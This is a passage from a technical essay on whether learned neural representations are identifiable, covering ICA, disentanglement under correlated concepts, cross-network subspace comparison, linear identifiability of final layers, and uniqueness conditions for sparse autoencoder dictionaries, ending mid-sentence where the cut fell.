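We also can't expect to observe every combination. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, but only 760 if we take the concepts two at a time, so Roth and colleagues check only pairs. Their training penalty measures how far the most isolated possible pair of values is from the nearest observed one. On images of three-dimensional shapes, a standard model scored 70.7 out of 100 for disentanglement with independent factors, and 38.0 when one factor was correlated with all the others. With the penalty, the scores were 91.2 and 63.5, so correlation still did a lot of harm, but less. Roth and colleagues measured the scores on test images without correlations. This matters because, as Almudévar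 and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, many such scores assume independent factors.

### Holding one concept still

If we can fix a concept, the 0.6 example becomes easy. Among texts with the same value of c₂, two activations differ by

h − h′ = (c₁ − c₁′)u₁

which points along u₁, the direction ICA missed. Ahuja and colleagues use the same idea without knowing which concept is fixed or at what value. They look for a coordinate of the representation that stays constant on the selected data. If that coordinate also depended on another concept, it would change whenever the other concept did, so it must measure the fixed concept alone, up to shift and scale.

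The result holds for polynomial mixings, and the data can come from an experiment or from selecting existing examples. The concepts can have any distribution, as long as the other concepts still vary freely when one is held fixed. Fixing "dog" at "yes" breaks that condition because it also fixes "animal". Ahuja and colleagues recover blocks of concepts up to a linear map and a shift when interventions only make a concept's possible values independent of its causes, without holding it constant.

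### Using what each concept changes in an image

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues look for the missing information in the pixels. In their model, concept strengths z produce an image x = g(z), and a trained encoder computes the activation e = f(x) = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. They want to find a matrix M such that Me equals z up to the order and scale of its entries.

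Column k of the Jacobian J_g shows how each pixel changes when concept k changes slightly. Under the disjoint mechanism criterion (DMA), no two concepts affect the same pixel in a given image. For example, a bird's head colour and wing colour affect different pixels. The pixels that each concept affects may differ from one image to the next.

In practice we have f but not g, so Leemann and colleagues assume a faithful encoder. Besides satisfying f(g(z)) = Dz, such an encoder ignores any small change to the pixels that is perpendicular to everything the concepts can do. These two properties imply

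J_f = D·J_g⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. When the columns of J_g are perpendicular, the rows of J_g⁺ are the same pixel patterns, rescaled. Each row of M·J_f is therefore a weighted sum of the concepts' patterns, with weights from MD. If the patterns don't overlap, the sums can avoid overlapping only if each contains a single pattern. So if we find an M that makes the rows of M·J_f disjoint, MD can only reorder and rescale the concepts. The distribution of z plays no part in this argument, so the concepts may have any correlation.

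The independent mechanism property (IMA) of Gresele and colleagues is a weaker criterion that requires only perpendicular columns. Perpendicular rows of M·J_f at one image still leave a rotation undetermined, as whitening did. To remove it, Leemann and colleagues need a second image in which the strength of each concept's effect has changed by a different ratio. The different ratios play the same role as unequal variances in PCA. In their example, "left sky" and "right sky" always affect the image equally strongly, so "upper sky" and "lower sky" would fit just as well.

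The methods behaved as the theorems predict on synthetic images with exactly computed encoders. DMA recovered the concepts perfectly on images of four bars where IMA's extra condition did not hold. On images of one bar with overlapping effects, only IMA succeeded.

Leemann and colleagues then trained four kinds of autoencoder on images of coloured shapes, each with three pairs of correlated concepts. They scored each result from 0 to 1 by how closely directions and true concepts matched one to one. DMA scored highest in 11 of the 12 cases. It improved on the autoencoder's own axes by up to 29%, but by 10% or less in seven of those 11. In the case with the largest gain, the axes scored 0.497, PCA 0.263, ICA 0.574, IMA 0.617 and DMA 0.641. ICA beat the axes in only one other case, and PCA never did.

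When the concepts were Gaussian, DMA and IMA led the autoencoder by an average of 0.145 at correlations up to 0.85. Above that, the lead disappeared, possibly because the autoencoder no longer separated the two concepts at all.

The results for an image classifier are less encouraging. Here s is the spread of the difference between two correlated concepts, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation:

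| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

DMA outscores ICA when the concepts are correlated, mainly because ICA's score drops sharply. DMA's own score never exceeds 0.435, which is far from recovering the concepts. Leemann and colleagues also extracted 30 concepts from the 512-dimensional activation of a classifier of bird photographs. One concept ran from black birds to white birds. They could not score these concepts in the same way because nobody knows the true concepts behind real photographs. They acknowledge that most real images satisfy neither criterion exactly.

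### Mechanistic independence

These theorems recover single directions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, extend the idea to sources with several dimensions, defining each by what it does to the observed data instead of by its distribution. They propose several types of independence:

| Type | Requirement | An image that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Different sources change different pixels | One object casts a shadow on another |
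| M | The pixel sets may overlap, but neither contains the other | An object is visible only in its reflection |
| S | The Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries when the axes follow the true sources | Two one-dimensional sources may violate it if they share more than half their pixels |
| H₂ | The image is a sum of one contribution from each source | One object partly hides another |

Type D implies the others. In an example of type S, two one-dimensional sources affect five pixels, with effects (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The true axes have six nonzero entries in total. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), which cancels the shared pixel but leaves four nonzero entries, and any other mixture has five. A pair of axes that includes a mixture therefore has at least seven.

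Each type has its own version of irreducibility. For example, a source is irreducible of type D if we can't split it into parts that change different pixels. Suppose the true sources are independent and irreducible in one of these senses, and a learned decoder produces the same images from blocks that are independent in the same sense. Then each learned block is an invertible function of one true source. Types M and H₂ need further conditions, and the result extends from small regions to the whole space only if the set of possible source values doesn't have certain kinds of gaps or holes.

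This resembles the theorem for ISA, but it allows the sources to be correlated. It recovers each subspace only up to a nonlinear map, whereas linear ISA recovers it up to a rotation. The theorems also require that every source can vary slightly in every direction whatever the values of the others, which rules out strict nesting and mutual exclusion.

Nobody can optimise type S directly, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute penalty that grows when two blocks affect the same output. They trained 120 autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five sources of three dimensions each. The penalty worked well when the sources shared few outputs, but with more overlap, training was more likely to stop at a poor solution. In another test, they used images of two balls that varied in position and colour and never overlapped. A decoder that added up one image per ball scored 99.6 out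 of 100 over five seeds for separating the balls, after allowing for the balls being interchangeable.

### Could we check any of this on a language model?

Most of this evidence comes from images, where an object occupies a limited set of pixels. Text has no close equivalent. Changing a passage from English to French changes nearly every word, including the words that carry its sentiment, so language and sentiment violate DMA. Tokens are also discrete, and a small change in a concept may leave the text unchanged, so the Jacobian of g may not exist.

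If we applied the mechanistic criteria to activations, with neurons in place of pixels, types D, M and S would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. We can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks without changing its output, and a rotation changes which entries are zero. Type H₂ doesn't have this problem, but if activations are a linear function of the concepts, every choice of axes passes its test.

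| Assumption | What it recovers | Can we check it on activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise mean independence | Directions, if the cumulants differ enough | Yes, for the components a method returns |
| Independence given a label | An invertible function of each source | Partly, within each label |
| Independent supports | Directions, if the mixing is linear or polynomial | Only weakly, because a missing pair may just be rare |
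| One concept held fixed | That concept, up to shift and scale | Partly, with texts in which we control the concept |
| DMA or IMA with a faithful encoder | Directions | No, without a model of how concepts produce text |
| Mechanistic independence | Subspaces, up to an invertible map | Types D, M and S only relative to chosen coordinates |

The returned components can pass a check and still be wrong, so passing is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 0.6 example, c₁ and n pass every test of independence, although the direction returned for c₁ is wrong and n isn't a concept.

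Changing the mix of texts is a more informative test. If the coefficient linking the two concepts is 0.6 in news articles and 0.2 in fiction, and the network represents both concepts the same way in both corpora, ICA will return u₁ + 0.6u₂ on the news articles and u₁ + 0.2u₂ on the fiction. We could detect this shift without labels and conclude that the direction depends partly on the texts. We would miss it if we compared only the planes, because both directions lie in the plane spanned by u₁ and u₂.

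## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same subspaces?

If the data and the training objective determine a subspace, networks trained from different seeds should all contain it, so retraining is a test of statistical identifiability. Comparing subspaces across networks is difficult because large subspaces overlap by chance and the networks' activations have no common coordinates.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

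Take two k-dimensional subspaces of the same d-dimensional space, and let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit axes for them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on, up to k angles. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, their cosines are the singular values of UᵀV. The subspace overlap is the average squared cosine:

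overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = tr(P₁P₂)/k

Here P₁ = UUᵀ and P₂ = VVᵀ are the projections onto the two subspaces, so the overlap doesn't depend on the choice of axes within each one. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For subspaces of different dimensions, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides by the smaller dimension, so a line inside a plane scores 1.

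Unrelated subspaces do not score 0. If the second subspace is random, its projection favours no direction on average, so E[P₂] is a multiple of the identity. Its trace is k, so the multiple is k/d, and

E[tr(P₁P₂)]/k = tr(P₁ · (k/d)I)/k = k/d

which is also the baseline in *Keep It CALM* (2026). Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space overlap by 8% on average. If each subspace fills 60% of the space, the average is 60%, and an observed overlap of 70% is only a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. Subspaces that large can't avoid each other, and their overlap is always at least a third.

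The chance level also depends on the similarity score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* averages the cosines of the principal angles without squaring them, and uses 1,000 pairs of random subspaces as a baseline. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average cosine of about 0.25, three times their average squared cosine. Their smallest principal angle is about 56 degrees, so one pair of fairly close directions is weak evidence of a shared subspace.

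Even k/d can be too low a baseline for overlap. Suppose nearly all the variance of the activations lies in 100 of the 768 dimensions, and a method chooses its 64-dimensional subspace only from within those 100. Two random choices would then overlap by 64%, rather than the 8% given by k/d.

### Comparing networks without common coordinates

Subspace overlap is defined only for subspaces of the same space, but two networks have different activation spaces even if those spaces have the same number of dimensions. The usual solution is to run both networks on the same n inputs. Each entry of a layer's activation vector then takes n values, which form a vector in n-dimensional space, and the vectors for all the layer's entries span a subspace of that space.

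Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the principal angles between two such subspaces. It first finds a weighted sum of one network's entries and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations are the cosines of the principal angles, so the chance formula applies again, with n in place of d. For two unrelated layers of 768 entries each, compared on 2,000 inputs, the average squared correlation is about 38%, and with 768 inputs or fewer it is 100%.

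Every similarity score ignores some differences between networks, and a high score is no evidence that the networks agree in those respects:

| Score | What it ignores | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Whether distances and angles agree |
| CKA (centred kernel alignment), linear version | Rotation and overall scale | Whether individual axes agree |
| Correlation of matched units | Order and scale of the units | Whether units that don't match span the same subspaces |

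CCA and CKA also compare entire layers. If two layers are identical except for a rotation, both scores are perfect no matter how we split the layers into subspaces. High similarity means that a subspace in one network has a counterpart in the other, but we can't use it to determine which subspace represents a concept.

### Which axes does the architecture single out?

Whether we should expect individual axes to agree depends on the layer. In an ordinary hidden layer, we can swap two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing connections, and the network computes the same function. In the many networks that use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, we can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the function.

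The next layer generally can't undo a rotation applied before the ReLU. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The layer therefore has a preferred basis, meaning axes that the architecture treats differently from all others.

| Part of the network | Changes that later weights can undo | Preferred basis from the architecture? |
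|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | Yes, the neurons |
| Activations between transformer blocks | One rotation applied throughout | No |
| Value vectors of an attention head | Any invertible linear map | No |

Training can favour some axes even where the architecture doesn't. Adam, a common optimiser, sets the step size separately for each weight, so rotating the coordinates changes the course of training.

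Some networks' weights can be changed in further ways without changing the network's function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs three layers in which the function of each neighbouring pair determines its weights, but the function of all three does not determine theirs. This happens because the third layer's neurons never receive a negative value from the layers before them, so ReLU has no effect there and the layer is linear. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which the weights of the early layers remain identifiable when another layer follows.

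Even if two networks each have a preferred basis, the axes in one may represent different combinations of the underlying features than the axes in the other.

### Convergent learning

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for shared axes in four image classifiers with the same architecture, different seeds and nearly equal accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most. This best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less for 17% of units in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

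Some of these units may have no partner because the networks divide the same subspace differently. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one network uses six units to span a subspace for human faces and the other uses five. A one-to-one matching would then leave one unit without a partner, even though the subspaces are the same.

Li and colleagues tested whether a few units in one network could predict a unit in another. They predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 of the 96 units was enough, though the error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 of the 256 units did almost as well as all of them. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the basis vectors within them.

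The evidence for this covers only the first two layers. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not say why. The layers may really differ, but a weak penalty *reduced* the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, which suggests that the fitting procedure caused part of the error.

Later work found that individual neurons rarely recur across language models either. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five separately trained GPT-2 models, in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for universality. It also cites the 2019 study that introduced CKA, which reliably matched the representations of networks with different initialisations. The two results are compatible because CKA ignores rotation.

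The neurons that recur may be the easiest to interpret. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored the neurons of four image models by how selectively they respond. In all twelve comparisons, more selective neurons were more likely to have a counterpart in the other model. The pattern was weaker across three language models.

### The final layer

For the final layer of many networks, there is a theorem about what different runs must share. It applies to the classifiers and language models described earlier, whose probability for a label or next token y is

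p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the final-layer activation and g(y) is a learned vector for y. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. For any token y and a reference token y₀,

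log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x)

Two models with the same probabilities have the same left-hand side, so their right-hand sides are equal too. If f(x) has d entries, we choose d tokens and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) in the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix is the same for every x. This argument does not require independent sources or true concepts, because it concerns only the agreement between two models.

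The condition that the matrices be invertible is called diversity, and it requires at least d + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 model has more than enough, since d is 768 and its labels are about 50,000 tokens. The image classifiers in *Convergent Learning* have too few, with 4,096 units before the output and only 1,000 labels.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows models of different widths. Suppose the final layer has three entries, but all the differences g(y) − g(y₀) lie in the plane of the first two. Then the third entry never affects a prediction, so it can be any function of the input. In general, equal predictions determine only the part of the activation that affects them, again up to an invertible linear map. This part has the same dimension in all models with the same predictions, whatever the models' widths.

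This affects probing, the practice of reading a concept from activations with a linear classifier. Suppose a linear function of a text's activation gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" if we appended the question "Is the text written in English?". If that function and the answer both depend only on the determined part of the activation, every model with the same next-token probabilities has such a function too. A probe that depends on the rest of the activation may work in one model and fail in another.

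Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple example of the same problem that applies to any layer. If we append coordinates to a representation and have the rest of the network ignore them, the predictions stay the same, but a probe can find the appended information. Equal predictions therefore can't establish that a representation lacks a concept.

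Where the theorem applies, each plane in one network corresponds to exactly one plane in the other, but the angles between planes may differ. For example, the heading and speed planes may be at right angles in the first network but 60 degrees apart in the second. Deleting the heading plane by perpendicular projection would then leave speed unchanged in the first network but weaken it in the second.

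Both theorems assume that the two models make equal predictions. Models trained with enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation would do so, but Marconato and colleagues point out that real ones may not, because a fixed width limits which distributions a model can represent. The formula also gives every text a positive probability, although some texts never occur. The theorem also requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

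In experiments on small images, Roeder and colleagues found that the linear similarity between two runs rose with training time, the amount of data and the size of the network, as the theory predicts. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 using SVCCA, which keeps only the leading principal components before applying CCA, because noisy directions can otherwise produce high correlations. The final layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were. Chance correlation should affect all four layers about equally, so it doesn't explain the difference.

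### When predictions are only nearly equal

Real models never make exactly equal predictions, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when predictions differ even slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure in machine learning. They proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final layers are far from linearly related.

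A case with four labels and two dimensions shows how. In the first model, the vectors g(y) for labels A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, each with length 10. Each input's activation has length 1 and points the same way as its label's vector. The second model is the same except that B and C have changed places:

| Label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
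| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map takes the first model's activations to the second's. In the first model A and C are opposites, so any linear map must send them to opposite points, but in the second model they are at right angles. Longer vectors g(y) reduce the divergence further without changing the activations.

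The proof for equal predictions fails here because it uses the log-ratios between all labels, including the very unlikely ones. For an input labelled A, the first model makes B about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the second does the reverse. Both probabilities are so small that the difference barely affects the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance, based on how log-ratios vary over inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the representations differ by at most 2dε on a measure that ignores invertible linear maps. They also found that classifiers of small photographs with similar performance could have substantially different representations, through a mechanism like the one in the proof. On synthetic data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations.

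I expect this problem to be milder in language models than in classifiers with one correct label per input. Many next tokens are plausible after most texts, so training constrains more of the log-ratios. But most of the 50,000 tokens are still very unlikely in any given context, and the KL divergence is a poor measure of differences in their log-ratios.

### From the final layer to the inner ones

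Much interpretability work concerns inner layers, where the step to the output is nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues, whose definition of near-identifiability allows an error ε, prove a theorem for these layers. They split the network into f, which computes the inner activation, and g, which computes the output from it. Their main assumption is that g is (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for nearby activations z and z′

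‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖

so g stretches or shrinks short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The theorem also requires that

- all runs that minimise the loss compute the same outputs,
- g is smooth and never maps two activations to the same output, and
- the activations fill a convex region, one without holes or dents.

The activations of any two such runs then agree up to a rigid map, which combines a rotation or reflection with a shift. The error is at most

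ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the cloud of activations and c_D depends only on its dimension D.

In the proof, the two runs have the same output, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so the map T = g′⁻¹∘g turns the first run's activations into the second's. T changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L², so no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By an older theorem of geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly. The second condition also excludes the ignored coordinates that Sevetlidis describes.

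The bound is too loose to guarantee much for real networks. The constant c_D is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three, and it doesn't decrease in higher dimensions. With L = 0.01 and three dimensions, the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the cloud. The bound falls below one diameter only if g changes distances by no more than about 0.14%. The theorem is more useful as a prediction that agreement improves as g comes closer to preserving distances.

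Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction with pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders reduced each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, and a single setting, L, controlled how far the decoder could distort distances. The error after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero as L decreased, roughly along the predicted curve. The autoencoders did not reconstruct the images perfectly, so agreement did not require an accurate model of the data. At the extreme setting the network is linear and the task reduces to a form of PCA, so agreement is expected there.

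The theorem's application to language models has a gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the final layer as the output, but equal predictions determine that layer only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch distances by any factor, and this carries over to T. Equal predictions do determine the log-probabilities, so we could use those as the output instead, but then the step from the final layer to the log-probabilities would also have to preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues argue that common training techniques push networks toward preserving distances, and they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test.

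### Removing the rotation with ICA

A second theorem of Nelson and colleagues is about individual axes. Suppose two runs agree up to an invertible linear map, with error ε. If we whiten the activations and apply ICA separately for each run, the resulting axes agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′.

This requires the ICA contrast function to have a sharp optimum, unique up to order and sign, but it does not require independent sources to exist. The components can therefore be repeatable even if they don't correspond to real sources, like the "as independent as possible" components that Theis warned about. For a plane of evenly spread headings, the contrast function is flat, so the condition fails and the axes are not determined. The constants also grow if some direction has very little variance, because whitening magnifies the errors there.

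Nelson and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in pretrained networks. Pythia is a family of language models, ResNet-18 is an image classifier, and masked autoencoders reconstruct images from versions with parts hidden. The numbers are average errors as a share of the cloud's diameter, after the best alignment of each kind:

| Pair of networks | Order and sign only | Rigid map and scale | Linear map | ICA, then order and sign |
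|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Rotation accounts for much of the disagreement between individual units, as we would expect from *Convergent Learning*. For the masked autoencoders, a linear map leaves less than half the error that a rigid map does, so these networks also differ by stretching. ICA closes 25% to 59% of the gap between the first two columns without any information about which activations correspond. It does worst on Pythia, where its axes agree only slightly better than the original units.

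Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but I find this hard to judge. Pythia's error of 0.131 is more than twice that of either pair of masked autoencoders, even though the exact theorem covers Pythia's final layer. Errors are measured relative to the diameter, the largest distance between any two activations, so a few outliers can make every error look small, and the table includes no trivial baseline. The alignments were also fitted and scored on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most free parameters. For Pythia and ResNet-18, the test used only the last layer before the output, so it provides no evidence about the inner layers of language models.

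If the process that generated the data also nearly preserves distances, the same argument can show that networks recover the true sources as well as agree with each other. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under this condition, an autoencoder followed by ICA approximately recovers the sources if they are independent and non-Gaussian and reconstruction is perfect. On four image data sets with known factors, ICA raised an ordinary autoencoder's average score for separating the factors from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. But Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose among training settings, and on photographs of a real robot the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44.

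They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, and trained classifiers to detect whether an experiment had altered a given gene. The classifiers used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. On images from unseen batches, the classifiers did better for all six genes with ICA's axes than with a random rotation of the same whitened activations. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with the random rotation, where 0.5 is chance.

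## When does sparsity determine a dictionary of features?

ICA and ISA assume an invertible mixing, so the dimensions of their sources can add up to at most d, the number of entries in an activation. In superposition, a network represents more than d features. If it represents 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, for example, an invertible mixing matrix has only 768 columns, too few for each feature to have its own. SAEs therefore rely on sparsity instead of independence.

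### More sources than dimensions

When the number of sources K exceeds the activation's dimension d, the mixing matrix A in x = As has more columns than rows. For example, with 4,096 sources and 768 dimensions, we can change s in at least 3,328 independent ways without changing x. We therefore can't compute the sources from the activation with a linear map, even if we know A exactly.

We may still be able to find the directions. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that if the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, their directions are identifiable up to order and scale whenever no two are parallel, however many sources there are. If one source is Gaussian, almost every mixing is identifiable with up to d(d−1)/2 sources in d dimensions, which is 294,528 sources for d = 768. Three directions in a plane exceed this limit.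 For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the source along (1, 1) is Gaussian, replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2) can fit the data equally well.

So independence could in principle determine a dictionary under superposition. In practice, Wang and Seigal's algorithm decomposes the fourth-order cumulants, and a 768-dimensional activation has about 14.6 billion distinct ones. Even if we knew the right directions, we would still need another assumption to work out which features are active on a given input.

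Sparsity requires that each activation x equal Dz, where D is the dictionary and at most k of the K entries of z are nonzero. This constraint applies to each activation separately and allows the features to be partly, but not completely, dependent on each other.

### One activation, two sparse codes

Take three dictionary directions in a plane, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) has two codes:

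(2, 1) = 2v₁ + v₂ = v₁ + √2·v₃

Both coefficient vectors have two nonzero entries, all positive, so a limit of k = 2 doesn't distinguish between them. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients is lower for the second (2.41 against 3), but that is a different criterion from the number of active features.

This is another form of the ambiguity of rotation within a subspace. Any two of the three vectors are a pair of axes for the plane, so choosing a code means choosing axes. If the plane represents compass headings, most headings need two nonzero entries whichever pair we choose, so counting nonzero entries doesn't favour any pair. ISA allows infinitely many pairs of axes, whereas a fixed dictionary allows only a few. When we also have to learn the dictionary, infinitely many pairs can be possible again.

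### When is the code unique?

Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference w has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Dw = 0. Codes are therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state this condition in terms of the dictionary's spark, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. The spark must exceed 2k. In the example the spark is 3, so codes are unique for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, codes can be unique only if k is at most d/2.

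Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, but the mutual coherence μ is easy to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a classical result that every code with at most k nonzero entries is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The proof uses the matrix of inner products between any 2k directions. This matrix has ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. If this bound is positive, the directions are linearly independent.

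The coherence condition is too strict for SAEs of typical size. The Welch bound implies that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, however they are arranged. The condition can therefore guarantee unique codes for at most 15 active features, and many SAEs use 40 or more. Randomly chosen directions would have a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness for only two or three active features. But codes may be unique even when the condition fails, because it depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most.

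The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers whole combinations instead. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ < 1. If it holds for all vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, it applies to the difference between two codes. When both codes reconstruct an activation with an error of at most ε, D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ)

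Two codes that fit the same data point almost perfectly must then be almost equal. In the three-vector example, the codes differ by (1, 1, −√2). This difference has squared length 4, but D maps it to zero, which is impossible for any δ below 1.

There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 80 directions out of 4,096, so nobody can check them all.

### When is the dictionary unique?

The conditions above assume a known dictionary. To learn one, we also need samples in which different combinations of entries are active. If v₁ and v₂ always occur together, we can replace them with two other vectors that span the same plane and adjust the coefficients without making the codes less sparse. The data then determine the plane, but not v₁ and v₂ themselves.

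Now suppose v₁ occurs with v₂ in some activations and with v₄ in others. With k = 2, these activations lie in two planes that intersect along the line of v₁, which determines v₁ up to scale. But v₂ could still be any direction in its plane other than that line, unless it also occurs with another feature. Sparsity therefore determines the subspaces, and their intersections determine the feature directions.

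Wang and colleagues give a proof that a variant called the ordered SAE recovers the true dictionary exactly, including the order of its entries. But the proof derives the dictionary's uniqueness from the spark condition alone, and uniqueness also requires a condition on co-occurrence.

An ordered SAE trains its first dictionary entry to reconstruct activations as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. On synthetic data with 100 directions in 80 dimensions, its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, separate runs agreed more on the order of the entries than runs of Matryoshka SAEs, which order their entries only in groups. However, they agreed less on the directions themselves, on average.

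### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two runs could learn the same directions but differ in which features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore define identifiability for both the dictionary and the codes of an SAE in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionaries of two runs must match to within one tolerance, and their codes to within another, after entries are reordered and signs are flipped.

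They prove that two encoders can share a dictionary and have the same reconstruction error but activate different entries on the same input. Their proof constructs a dictionary with four directions in one plane: two perpendicular axes e₁ and e₂, and two more vectors proportional to e₁ + κe₂ and κe₁ + e₂, with κ between 0 and 1. Either pair can describe any point in that plane, so for every encoder there is another with the same reconstruction error that activates different entries on some inputs.

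The theorem concerns one specially built dictionary. Its directions all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so no SAE trained on real activations would learn it. But the same ambiguity can affect part of a realistic dictionary if several of its directions lie in the same plane.

### Checking only the combinations that occur

Nelson and colleagues make the RIP practical by ignoring combinations of entries that never occur. Let S be the set of entries active in at least one of two randomly chosen activations. The dictionary satisfies the *approximate* RIP at level δ if the inequality above holds for all coefficients on S, for almost every such pair of activations.

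To measure this, they take the matrix G of inner products among the directions in S and compute

tr(G²)/|S| − 1

which is the sum of all squared cosines between different directions in S, divided by the size of S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.10. A standard SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so directions that are active together, or nearly so, are closer to each other than random ones. But the score is an average. Adding an exact duplicate to the 80 directions raises it by only about 0.025, even though no δ below 1 is then possible.

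Their main theorem says that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy the following conditions:

- The approximate RIP holds at some level δ < 1.
- For every entry, some two activations share that entry and no other. Any two entries also occur separately.
- Whenever a set of k entries is active, their coefficients vary in all k directions.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error never exceeds a small limit ε.

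With v and v′ for matching directions in the two dictionaries, up to sign, the bound is

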